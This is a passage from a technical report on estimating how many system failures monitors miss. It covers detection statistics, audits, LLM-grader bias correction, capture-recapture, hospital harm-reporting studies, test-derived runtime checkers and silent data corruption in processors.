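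The calculation of these delays assumes that requests are independent and that the operators know both error rates. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 2% is poor at detecting a rise to 1.1%, because its score tends to fall whenever the error rate is below about 1.44%. A CUSUM designed for smaller changes would detect them sooner but react more slowly to large ones. Errors that come in bursts cause more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

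Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to detecting when a language model begins to hallucinate (write something unsupported). Such models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Itkin estimated that the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100 tokens. At that false alarm rate, every detector he tested caught less than a third of the onsets, and the best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to catch the ones they did. The hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm often came after the passage had ended.

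The false-alarm rate was also high for practical use. The texts were about 120 tokens long, so a text with no hallucinations would set off more than one false alarm on average. The 1.3-token limit is uncertain, because Itkin calculated it from a simplified statistical model that fitted the data poorly. But he found that the score his best detector learned used less than a quarter of the estimated evidence in the data, which would lengthen the delay even if the limit were right.

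### Combining weak signals

CUSUM combines weak evidence over time. Operators can also combine different kinds of evidence about the same output or event.

In the example with a million outputs a day, suppose a second check has the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the first. If the two checks make independent mistakes and operators investigate only outputs that both flag, the detection rate falls to 81% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. Reviewers then get about 181 alarms a day, few enough to check them all and confirm 81 failures. A second check could therefore be more useful than ranking, although it costs money to run and operators miss the failures that only one check flags.

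This gain depends heavily on the two checks raising false alarms independently. Unusual but healthy requests may trigger both. If the second check flags 20% of the healthy outputs that the first one flagged, there will be about 2,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing 500 randomly chosen alerts will confirm only about 19 failures.

The Optus engineers and call center staff had several weak signals between them. One was the two alerts. Another was a rise in call failure rates, which engineers did not notice when they checked the upgrade. Optus also found records of five customers who had called before the company knew of the outage to say they couldn't reach the emergency number. The call center staff hadn't heard of any outage, so they looked for a fault in each caller's phone or the nearby network.

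Suppose a serious failure follows one upgrade in 100, and each of five independent signals is three times as likely after a failed upgrade as after a successful one. One signal raises the probability of a failure from 1% to about 3%, and all five together raise it to 71%. But two alerts set off by the same harmless step in an upgrade are not independent, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence.

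Someone also has to receive all the signals. After the outage, Optus required call center staff to escalate every customer report of a failed emergency call. Engineers will now have to investigate some failures caused by broken phones.

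## Estimating how many failures went undetected

Detection coverage is the share of all failures that monitors catch, and a list of detected failures gives only the numerator. Monitors that caught 500 failures last year had 50% coverage if they missed another 500, but 5% if they missed another 9,500. A longer list the following year could mean better detection or more failures.

To estimate the total number of failures, including undetected ones, operators need to find some failures without relying on the monitor. They can cause failures themselves, check a random sample of the cases the monitor passed, or compare the failures found by two separate methods.

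### Injecting known faults

In a fault injection experiment, the estimated coverage is the number of failures detected divided by the number that the injected faults caused. In the OpenStack experiment, 439 of the 480 failures left a serious log entry, so an alarm on every such entry would have had 91% coverage. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments, is 89% to 94%.

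The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for a poor choice of faults. Suppose a team injects 200 faults, all of which cause failures.

| Kind of failure | Injected | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or timeout | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Wrong result without an error | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 200 | 157 | 79% |

The interval for total coverage is 72% to 84%. But only a quarter of the injected failures were silent, and if half of real failures are silent, true coverage is 59%. Injecting 2,000 faults in the same proportions would narrow the interval to 77–80% without correcting for this difference.

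If the team knows what share of real failures each kind makes up, it can correct for this by weighting the detection rates by those shares. Silent failures make up 36% of Lou and colleagues' bug reports, and with that share, coverage would be 70%. If silent failures are a tenth as likely as explicit ones to be reported, their true share is 85%, and coverage would be 32%. Not knowing which failures occur in practice adds much more uncertainty to the estimate than injecting only 200 faults does.

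Repeated use also makes injection less informative. A team that closes every gap its injections reveal and then injects the same faults again will measure a 100% detection rate.

### Diagnostic coverage

Two safety standards weight failures by how often they happen. They are IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles. Both use a measure called diagnostic coverage, DC:

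DC = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Failures that leave the system in a safe state do not count, even if the diagnostics detect them. Here is an invented example for a car's brake controller.

| Dangerous failure | Rate per billion hours | Detected per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power | 60 | 60 |
| Corrupted memory | 30 | 27 |
| Sensor drift | 10 | 0 |

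The diagnostic coverage is 87 out of 100, or 87%, which leaves 13 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours.

Engineers have to get these rates from field data, handbooks or judgment. This works better for hardware, where a part may fail at a fairly steady rate, than for software, where a bug may cause a failure on every request in one installation and none in another. To get an accurate result, engineers also need a complete list of failures. If the engineers had not thought of sensor drift, they would have calculated a diagnostic coverage of 87 out of 90, or 97%.

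### Auditing cases that no monitor flagged

A random audit avoids the problem of choosing faults because it samples real failures in their natural proportions. Suppose a monitor caught 500 failures and left a million requests unflagged. The operators pick 1,000 of the unflagged requests at random, check each one thoroughly, and find three failures. That is 0.3% of the sample, which implies about 3,000 missed failures in the million.

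Because the audit found only three failures, the estimate of missed failures is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 600 to 8,800. At the bottom of the range, the audit would have had only a 2.5% chance of finding three or more failures, and at the top, only a 2.5% chance of finding three or fewer. Coverage is 500 out of 3,500, or 14%, with a range of 5% to 45%.

The precision depends mainly on how many failures the audit finds. The table assumes that larger audits find failures at the same rate.

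| Requests audited | Failures found | Range for missed failures | Range for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 600 to 8,800 | 5% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 2,000 to 4,300 | 10% to 20% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 2,700 to 3,400 | 13% to 16% |

At five minutes per request, the smallest of these audits takes about 83 hours and the largest about 8,300. The smallest may still be worth doing, because operators who believed their monitor caught 90% of failures would learn that it almost certainly catches fewer than half.

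Reviewers can make better use of their time by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose the monitor gives each request a score, and 50,000 of the unflagged requests have scores just below the threshold. If reviewers check 500 of these and 500 of the other 950,000, each failure they find in the first group represents 100 failures, and each one in the second represents 1,900. Sampling this way helps if most of the missed failures are near the threshold. Otherwise, the estimate may depend on whether reviewers find one failure or two in the second group.

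An audit needs to sample from all unflagged requests, not just those whose traces a tail sampler kept. Reviewers also need an oracle and enough data to use it. Otherwise they will pass the same wrong answers as the monitor, and the audit will overestimate coverage.

### When an audit finds nothing

Even if the 1,000 requests contain no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here it is 0.3%, or 3,000 of the million requests. So an audit that finds no failures cannot rule out the 3,000 estimated from the first audit.

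The rule also applies to fault injection. A team that injects 300 faults and detects them all can claim coverage of at least 99% for faults of that kind. To claim 99.9%, it would have to inject 3,000 faults and detect them all. If it missed one of the 300, it could claim only 98.4%.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, assessed the automated quality gate on their company's food-ordering agent. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations generated by a test program, and the gate flagged none of the conversations. By the rule of three, the gate catches at most 13% of such defects.

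In this case the code was stronger evidence than the statistics. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the quality scores that a language model had given the same conversations, so a low score could never make a conversation fail, however many the company tested.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Large audits take so long that operators may want to use an automated grader, such as a language model, in place of human reviewers. The grader will flag some healthy cases and pass some failures. Let π be the true share of failures, d the grader's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share that it flags is

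p = πd + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (d − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 article. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is, and they call d the sensitivity of a test and 1 − f its specificity.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% flags 6% of the cases in an audit.

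| Specificity | False-alarm rate | Estimated share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 6.3% |
| 97% | 3% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 93% | 7% | −1.4% |

If the specificity is 95% instead of 97%, the estimated share of failures falls by two-thirds. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point, operators need about 1,100 healthy cases with known labels, but studies often use fewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and tested it on 94 pairs that were not. GPT-5.4 got 91 right, a specificity of 96.8%, with a 95% interval from 91% to 99%. In the example above, that interval would be consistent with any share of failures from zero to about 6%. The study included this uncertainty in its results by recalculating them 10,000 times with resampled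 papers and error rates.

The estimate turns negative when the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such estimates to zero, which is reasonable for a single result but introduces a bias over many. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the correction overestimated the true share when it was 5% or less and the specificity was 95% or less. This happened mainly because negative estimates were raised to zero while high ones were left unchanged. Audits for rare failures will often fall in that range.

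The correction divides by d − f, so a grader that barely distinguishes failures from healthy cases gives very unstable estimates. Halving d − f roughly doubles the width of the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 finding that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

Fiedler also tested graders that were calibrated on one system and used on another. Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Its d − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's, and the interval for the second figure included zero. In one biology comparison, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Operators who update the system they monitor should therefore expect to recalibrate the grader.

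No correction works for a grader that flags nothing. The ordering agent's gate had detection and false-alarm rates that were both about zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. As Zhang and colleagues note, the true failure rate could be anything.

For rare failures, having people check what the grader flags is often better. Suppose the grader from the example, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, checks a sample of 100,000 of the million unflagged requests, and the sample contains 300 failures. The grader flags 240 of the failures and 2,991 healthy requests. Reviewers who check all 3,231 will find the 240 failures, and dividing 240 by the grader's sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 300. This is nearly as precise as a human audit of all 100,000 requests and takes about 3% of the work, and the false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate.

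To estimate the number of failures from an audit, operators have to know the grader's sensitivity (the share of failures it catches), which they can measure only on known failures. If those failures came from the monitor's own alarms or from customer complaints, they are probably easier to recognize than the failures in the audit. A grader that catches 80% of the known failures might catch only 40% of the unknown ones, in which case there would be twice as many failures as the audit estimates.

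### Comparing two lists of failures

Operators who lack the resources for an audit may already have two lists of failures from different channels, such as monitors and customer complaints. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between the two lists.

Suppose the monitors found 40 failures, customers reported 30, and 12 are on both lists. The monitors found 12 of the customers' 30, or 40%. If they find the same share of all failures, then their 40 are 40% of the total, which must be about 100. In general, if the channels find n₁ and n₂ failures with m in common,

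total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The two channels together found 58 different failures, so about 42 went undetected. Only 12 failures appeared in both channels, so the 95% range for the total number of failures is wide, roughly 75 to 145.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a failure on the first list is no more likely than any other failure to be on the second. This is seldom true, because an obvious failure is easier to find through any channel. Suppose there are really 150 failures, divided into two groups, and the channels are independent within each group.

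| Failures | Number | Monitors find | Customers report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 150 | 40 | 30 | 13 |

The formula gives 40 × 30 / 13, or about 92, instead of 150. The obvious failures make up most of the overlap, so each channel appears to find a larger share of the total than it does.

Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals, 50 and 100. But the estimate of 100 for the subtle group depends on a single shared failure. With two shared failures it would have been 50, and with none the formula would have given no answer. To separate the groups, operators also have to know which failures are subtle.

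Capture-recapture can estimate how many detectable failures both channels happened to miss, but not how many failures neither channel can detect. If the system also returned 1,000 wrong answers that passed the monitors' checks and looked right to customers, every number in the table would stay the same. A third list can help statisticians estimate how strongly the channels depend on each other, but it will miss the same failures if it also comes from people noticing symptoms.

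The estimate can also be too high. If engineers fix most problems within minutes of an alarm, customers have little to report, and the overlap shrinks. With only four shared failures instead of 12, the estimate would be 300. Poor record-keeping can also hide shared failures. If three of the 12 appear under different names in the two sources and staff fail to match them, the estimate rises to 133. *Cloud Uptime Archive* found little overlap between providers' announcements and users' reports, which could mean that many failures went unseen or that the two sources cover different kinds of problem.

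Operators can make one detection channel independent of the others by auditing a random sample of all requests, flagged and unflagged, because random sampling selects requests regardless of how obvious their failures are. If reviewers recognize every failure in the sample, the share that the monitors also caught is an unbiased estimate of the monitors' coverage.

### What record reviews found in US hospitals

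The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice done such an audit of hospitals, comparing the patient harm that hospitals recorded with the harm it found in patients' medical records. Hospitals must track harm to take part in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and they rely heavily on incident reports from staff.

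The first comparison, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), began with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008.

1. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, such as a condition that the patient did not have on admission, or a return to hospital within 30 days.
2. Physicians reviewed the 420 cases that the screening selected and identified 302 harm events.
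3. Investigators described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting systems had captured it. The replies covered 293 events.

The hospitals had captured 40 of the 293, or 14%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 18%. They had captured two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death.

The rate varied greatly by type of harm.

| Type of harm | Events | Captured |
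|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Early-stage or unstaged pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or other mental change from medication | 29 | 7 |
| Excessive bleeding from medication | 15 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

Falls made up 12.5% of the captured events but only 1.7% of all events, so a manager who relied on incident reports would have overestimated their share of events about sevenfold. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG they worried that underreporting could direct resources toward events that are easy to notice, such as falls, and away from problems that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

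Five out of five is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a true capture rate as low as 55% could produce it. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its work on patient harm, includes a 2025 report stating that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization.

Most of the unreported events were missed because staff did not recognize them as something to report, which administrators said was true of 62% of all events. Staff often assumed that a report required a visible mistake, or they had come to regard the harm as a normal side effect. None of the hospitals where investigators interviewed administrators had a list of events that staff must report. Another 25% of events were of types that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%.

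Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 captured events and changed a policy or practice in response to five of them. So fewer than 10% of the 293 events led to an investigation and fewer than 2% to a change, although doctors and nurses may well have treated the harm without filing a report.

The 14% capture rate is subject to errors in both directions. It may be too low because hospitals were answering about two years after the events and may have lost some reports or withheld them for legal reasons. It may be too high because the record review could miss harm that nobody wrote down or that was in cases the screening did not select, and staff probably reported such harm even less often. Capture-recapture could not estimate how much harm the review missed, because the investigators asked only about events they had found themselves and did not count incident reports about other events.

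Also, not every harm event is a failure in the sense of this report. HHS OIG counted harm from medical care whether or not anyone had made a mistake. In its later sample, it judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the events.

That sample was 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and reviewers found 299 harm events in their records. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, checked whether the hospitals' systems had captured these events. The hospitals' replies covered 266 events, of which they had failed to capture 49%, compared with 86% in the first study.

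The improvement is smaller than those two figures suggest. The hospitals had definitely captured only 94 of the 266, or 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that HHS OIG could not determine whether hospitals had captured another 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

The later study counted events in "other surveillance systems" as well as in incident reports. Fierce Healthcare reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events. In the first study, 18 of the 34 administrators interviewed said that their hospitals also reviewed records to find harm, but an event found that way counted only if it was in an incident reporting system. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the wider definition. The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff had not considered 46% of the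 missed events to be harm.

Outside bodies learned of far fewer events than the hospitals did. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals reported five of the 15 captured events, out of 94, that federal or state rules required them to report. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals reported seven other events voluntarily, so outside bodies received reports of 12 of the 266 events, not counting any reports to patient safety organizations, which federal law keeps confidential.

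## Checks that produce a signal where none existed

The file system HDFS lets users take a snapshot, which is a read-only copy of a directory. The copy should never change, but in one version, adding data to a file could also lengthen the snapshot's copy of it. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues reproduced this failure in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*. The events they recorded were identical in healthy and failing runs, so no rule about those events could have detected the failure. A check that read the file from the snapshot and compared its length with the original length detected it in 0.57 seconds.

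Reading the file added an observation, which raised the detection ceiling. If false alarms are negligible, the ceiling is 1 − q, where q is the share of failures that look healthy in the existing records. A new check that exposes a share c of these failures raises the ceiling to 1 − q(1 − c). In the invented example from the first section, q was 40%, so a check that exposed half of these failures would raise the ceiling from 60% to 80%.

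### Inferring rules from fixed bugs

A semantic checker tests whether a running system meets a specific guarantee, whereas a generic check looks for crashes, timeouts or high load. Programmers can write semantic checkers by hand, but large systems have many guarantees to check. One version of ZooKeeper had 2,853 public methods, each with its own expected behavior. Simple checks on function inputs are easier to write, but Lou and colleagues judged that these could have caught only 9% of the silent failures they studied.

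They therefore built Oathkeeper, which infers rules automatically from regression tests. Developers write these tests after fixing a bug to make sure that it does not come back. For each test, Oathkeeper does the following:

1. It runs the test on the fixed version and on the buggy version, and records the operations and state changes in both.
2. It searches the record of the fixed version for relations that fit one of 18 templates, such as "every A is followed by a B".
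3. It keeps the relations that the buggy version broke.
4. It discards any that fail when it runs the system's other tests.

For example, suppose the fixed version produces the events A, B, C, A, B and the buggy version produces A, B, C, A. In the fixed version, every A is followed by a B, and every C is followed by an A and a B. The buggy version still has an A after the C, so Oathkeeper drops the rule "C, then A". It keeps "A, then B" and "C, then B", which the buggy version breaks. The second rule may be a coincidence, in which case another test will probably eliminate it.

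Oathkeeper inferred 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka. Lou and colleagues tried the rules on seven failures that appeared 9 to 34 months after the old ones. Oathkeeper detected six of them, in 0.91 seconds on average, and reduced the systems' throughput by 1.27%. In one case, ZooKeeper's developers fixed a bug that left ephemeral nodes behind after their sessions ended. Nine months later, users reported another bug with the same effect, and the rules from the first fix detected it.

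In the seventh failure, a client had subscribed to changes in a piece of data in ZooKeeper. While that client was disconnected, another client deleted and recreated the data. When the first client reconnected, ZooKeeper reported that the data had been created, when it should have reported a change. One of the templates could have expressed the correct rule, but the old test was poor, so Oathkeeper inferred other rules.

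Oathkeeper would probably detect a smaller share than six out of seven in general, because Lou and colleagues chose failures that broke promises related to the old ones. In a later comparison without that condition, Oathkeeper's method detected five of 20 silent failures. It also raised some false alarms. In a trial deployment, 4% of the rules that came into use were wrong for ZooKeeper, 9% for HDFS and 12% for Kafka.

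### Turning tests into runtime checks

The later comparison was part of the evaluation of T2C, a tool that can use ordinary tests as well as regression tests. One ZooKeeper test creates an ephemeral node called "/stest", ends the session and checks that the node is gone. ZooKeeper passed this test, but in production some nodes with other names outlived their sessions. T2C turns the test into a check that works for any node:

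1. It starts from the test's assertion, the line that compares the result with the expected one, and works backward to find the code that the assertion needs. It leaves out operations that would change the system.
2. It runs the test and records the operations that come before the assertion, such as creating the node and closing the session.
3. It replaces specific values such as "/stest" with placeholders.
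4. It runs the new check during the original test and other passing tests, and discards it if it raises an alarm.

In production, T2C waits until real clients have performed the matching operations and then runs the check.

Lou and colleagues applied T2C to 2,172 tests from ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, and 672 became valid checkers. They then reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported, and the checkers detected 15 of them, with a median delay of 0.188 seconds. Developers had written the tests behind the successful checkers an average of 3.9 years before the failures. With only 20 failures, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 51% to 91%.

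Lou and colleagues give three reasons for the five misses. Some systems had no test for the broken promise, some tests had no useful assertion, and some tests were too complicated for T2C to generalize. In one of the five, HBase failed to apply a change to a table. When they added a nine-line test that changed a table's maximum file size and checked the result, T2C produced a checker that detected the failure. Oathkeeper's rules detected three of the other four failures, so the two tools together would have detected 18 of the 20 even without the new test.

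In the first section's example, 400 of 1,000 failures changed nothing observable, and operators responded to about 302 of the rest. If T2C exposed 75% of the 400 and operators acted on 90% of its alarms, they would respond to another 270, and coverage would rise from 30% to 57%. However, somebody had noticed all 20 failures in the evaluation, and unnoticed failures may be more likely to violate guarantees that no test covers. If T2C exposed only 25% of the 400, coverage would rise to 39%.

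To count false alarms, the researchers ran each system for 30 minutes under random workloads and disrupted the network every ten seconds.

| System | Checks run | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper | 31,997 | 403 | 1.3% |
| Cassandra | 9,905 | 100 | 1.0% |
| HDFS | 752 | 24 | 3.2% |
| HBase | 41,547 | 258 | 0.6% |

Nobody could investigate 403 alarms in half an hour, but nearly all of ZooKeeper's false alarms came from two tests. Switching off the checkers from those tests would remove most of the false alarms. The checkers reduced throughput by 4% on average and by 9.1% in Cassandra, the worst case.

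### Checks written by a language model

T2C works from the structure of a test, so it can misinterpret a number. Suppose a test adds the number 1 to an empty list and checks that the list's length is 1. The 1 in the assertion could be the item or the count. If T2C treats it as the item, the resulting checker will require a length of 5 after someone adds the number 5.

*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose of each test from its code, names and comments, and to write a checker based on that purpose. The checker keeps a "shadow state", a simplified record of what the system should contain. For the list, it might add one to a count whenever a program adds an item, subtract one whenever a program removes an item, and compare the count with the list's reported length. The model does not see the code of the tested methods when it writes the checker,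 because it might copy that code, including any bugs.

FlyCatcher with Claude Sonnet 4 used 400 tests from the same four systems as T2C to produce 300 checkers that raised no false alarms in the systems' full test suites, or 69 to 80 per system, compared with 13 to 30 for T2C. Only 48 checkers passed the initial validation on the model's first attempts, but 334 passed after it received error messages and tried again. Each test cost about $0.60 to process.

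To measure detection, Souza and colleagues made small changes to ZooKeeper's code. FlyCatcher's checkers exposed 26 (1.4%) of the 1,822 changes that the tests executed but did not detect. This is not a detection rate for failures, because the 1,822 include changes that caused none. The researchers inspected 30 of the changes that the checkers missed and found that 18 had no effect on the program's behavior and the other 12 would have mattered only in situations that the tests did not create. Since none of these 30 caused a failure, the rule of three implies that up to 10% of all the missed changes, or about 180, could have caused one. The checkers' detection rate for failures could therefore be as low as 13%.

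T2C's checkers detected five of the 26 changes. Souza and colleagues did not try T2C on the changes that FlyCatcher missed, so this comparison favors FlyCatcher.

False alarms were rare, with 169 in 5.5 million checks for ZooKeeper and none in 37,600 for Cassandra, but more than half of the checkers never ran in these trials. The checkers slowed the related tests by 2.7% in ZooKeeper, 17.3% in Cassandra and 40.3% in HBase. They should slow ordinary use less, because those tests trigger the checkers unusually often.

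### Processors that compute wrong results

All of these checkers are programs that rely on the processor to compute correctly. Some processors have manufacturing defects that occasionally produce a wrong result without a crash or an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 1,000 chips per million at Google silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of server, and they consider these figures lower bounds because their tests are not exhaustive. Alibaba, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have also discussed the problem publicly. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) report that published studies of large data centers found roughly one affected chip per thousand.

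The usual way to find these chips is a known-answer test, which runs a computation and compares the result with the correct one. Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes several ways to schedule such tests. For example, operators can test machines already out of service for maintenance, which adds little downtime but leaves out machines that rarely need maintenance. Or they can take every machine out of service at regular intervals, such as every 15 days, which covers them all but adds a lot of downtime.

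Another approach is to compare processors with each other. *SiliFuzz* (2021) generates short test programs by trying many inputs on software that simulates a processor, and favors inputs that exercise more of the simulator's code. It then runs the programs on many machines and looks for processor cores whose results differ.

Mitra and colleagues report how Google found defective machines of one widely used type. Their counts include machines whose defects caused crashes or silently corrupted data.

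| How Google found the defect | Machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks built into applications | 393 | 10% |

Each row includes only machines that the methods above it had missed. Tests therefore found 41% of the known defective machines, and the other 59% were already doing real work when something went wrong. The table leaves out any defective machines that nobody has found. Google's engineers often thought their tests were comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer defects, but further tests then revealed many more.

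One of Google's rules for suspicious events flags a core when operating system crashes are concentrated on it. For example, the rule might require at least five crashes in 30 days, with at least 80% of them on that core, and crashes in at least three different functions. A software bug would more likely cause crashes on several cores and in the same function. Over 70% of the cores that Google flagged this way turned out to corrupt data silently, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. Because the rule depends on crashes, it cannot find a core that corrupts data without causing any.

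### Why a defective chip can pass its tests

In Google's tests, the median chip known to corrupt data produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 1,220 hours. If errors occurred at random at that rate, a three-hour test would catch the chip about once in 400 attempts. With one test every 15 days, catching it would take about 17 years on average.

Real tests can do much better if they include the right program, because a chip may fail often on one program and never on others. But the right program is hard to identify. Vavelidou and colleagues found that errors depended heavily on what the processor had been doing just before. On a defective server, a given kind of instruction often failed at fewer than 1% of the places where it appeared in a program. Only one of the servers they analyzed produced errors when they tested an instruction by itself. A test can therefore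 run every instruction that a processor supports and still miss the defect.

Chips for training AI models have the same problem. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median chip known to be defective produced about one wrong output every 1,090 hours of checking.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, ten of which are defective and produce errors at that rate. Together, those ten would produce a wrong output about every four and a half days. Checks that covered 1% of the running time would catch one only about every 15 months. Some of the wrong outputs would do no lasting harm, but the company would not know which. More frequent checks would catch more errors but slow down training.

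Mitra and colleagues still see a use for occasional checks. A manufacturing defect is permanent, so operators need to catch only one error to identify the chip and remove it. But by then the chip may already have corrupted other results.

### Repeating the computation

Vavelidou and colleagues built ITHICA, a tool that makes a processor repeat individual instructions and compares the results. This can reveal a fault even though the same chip runs the instruction both times, because a faulty chip often produces a different result the second time.

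The researchers demonstrated this in a simulation. A program loaded a number from memory and used it in the same multiplication twice. They introduced a fault that made the processor treat the number as ready before it had arrived. The first multiplication used zero, but the number had arrived by the second, so that result was correct. Repetition can also detect a fault that affects both attempts, if the two results differ. In 24% of the errors that ITHICA detected on one group of real servers, both results were wrong but different from each other.

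The researchers ran ITHICA on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective. Using Google's test programs, repetition found 89 defective servers and the programs' own checks of their final output found 64, with 58 in common. The capture-recapture formula from the previous section gives a total of 89 × 64 / 58, or about 98. The two methods together found 95 servers, which suggested that only about three had been missed. But when the researchers added ITHICA's checks to other programs, they found 11 more. The estimate was too low because both methods used the same programs and missed defects that those programs did not trigger.

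Six servers failed the final output checks but passed ITHICA's. They may have made the same mistake both times they ran a computation, which repetition on the same chip cannot detect. Repetition also made programs take 2.2 times as long on average when ITHICA checked every arithmetic instruction separately, and 1.6 times as long when it checked them in blocks of eight.

### Synthetic requests, read-back and reconciliation

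Operators of ordinary services can use similar checks. They can send synthetic requests, which are test requests whose correct answers they already know. They can also retrieve data after storing it (read-back) or compare two separate records of the same events (reconciliation). These checks fix problems at different stages between a failure and the response to it.

| Check | Stage it repairs | What it still misses |
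|---|---|---|
| Synthetic request | Flagging, by supplying the right answer | Failures that affect only other requests |
| Read-back | Observable change, by revealing whether the data is there | Data lost after the last read |
| Reconciliation | Flagging, by comparing records that look normal separately | Errors that both records share |

None of them repairs the last stage, because someone still has to act on the alarm.

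Synthetic requests are best at detecting failures that affect many users. During the Optus outage, about 75% of emergency calls from the affected areas failed. If test calls had failed independently at the same rate, two calls would have had a 94% chance of revealing the problem. A failure that depends on particular data or timing is much harder to catch this way. In the T2C evaluation, Lou and colleagues redirected existing tests to the production system and ran them continuously. These tests detected only one of the 20 silent failures, because they always used the same inputs. Before filtering, an average of 47% of their checks raised false alarms, often because the production system was set up differently from the test environment.

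The result of a read-back depends on when the read happens and where the data comes from. On one server that Vavelidou and colleagues tested, the first two reads after a write returned the correct value. The test then cleared the data from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and the third read returned a wrong value. A program that checked the write by reading the data back immediately would not have detected the error.

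Reconciliation requires nearly complete records. Suppose a client and a server each log a million writes, and each log loses 0.1% of its entries at random. About 2,000 writes will appear in only one log, even if the system stored every write correctly. If the system lost ten writes, only about 0.5% of the mismatches would be real failures. Operators can filter out the rest by using read-back to check whether the data exists.

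### Promises that nobody wrote down

A check can cover only behavior that someone has specified in a test, a rule or a known answer. In one of the silent failures that Lou and colleagues studied, a section of an HBase table was on one server while HBase's directory listed it on another. The two locations obviously should match, but nobody had specified this.

Tools that learn from tests also learn the developers' assumptions. If the developers misunderstood what users needed, they may have made the same mistake in both the code and the tests. FlyCatcher's model writes checkers without access to the code, but this does not help if the tests are wrong too.

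A checker can also fail to run. Only 56% of T2C's checkers ran during the trials. The rest raised no alarms, just as they would have if they had run and found nothing wrong. Operators can tell the difference by counting how often each checker runs.

### Copies that agree on the wrong answer

Comparing copies of a service reveals an error only if the copies give different answers. Suppose two copies each answer one request in 1,000 incorrectly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one request in a million, and their wrong answers may still differ. But if 10% of each copy's errors come from a defect they share, both will give the same wrong answer to one request in 10,000. The comparison can then catch at most 90% of each copy's errors. A third copy with the same defect would not help catch the rest, because all three would agree.

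In the Kafka failure from the first section, both brokers ended up with message "b" at position 51, and neither had message "a". Comparing their logs would have shown no differences. To find the loss, someone would have had to compare the logs with the sender's record of confirmed messages.

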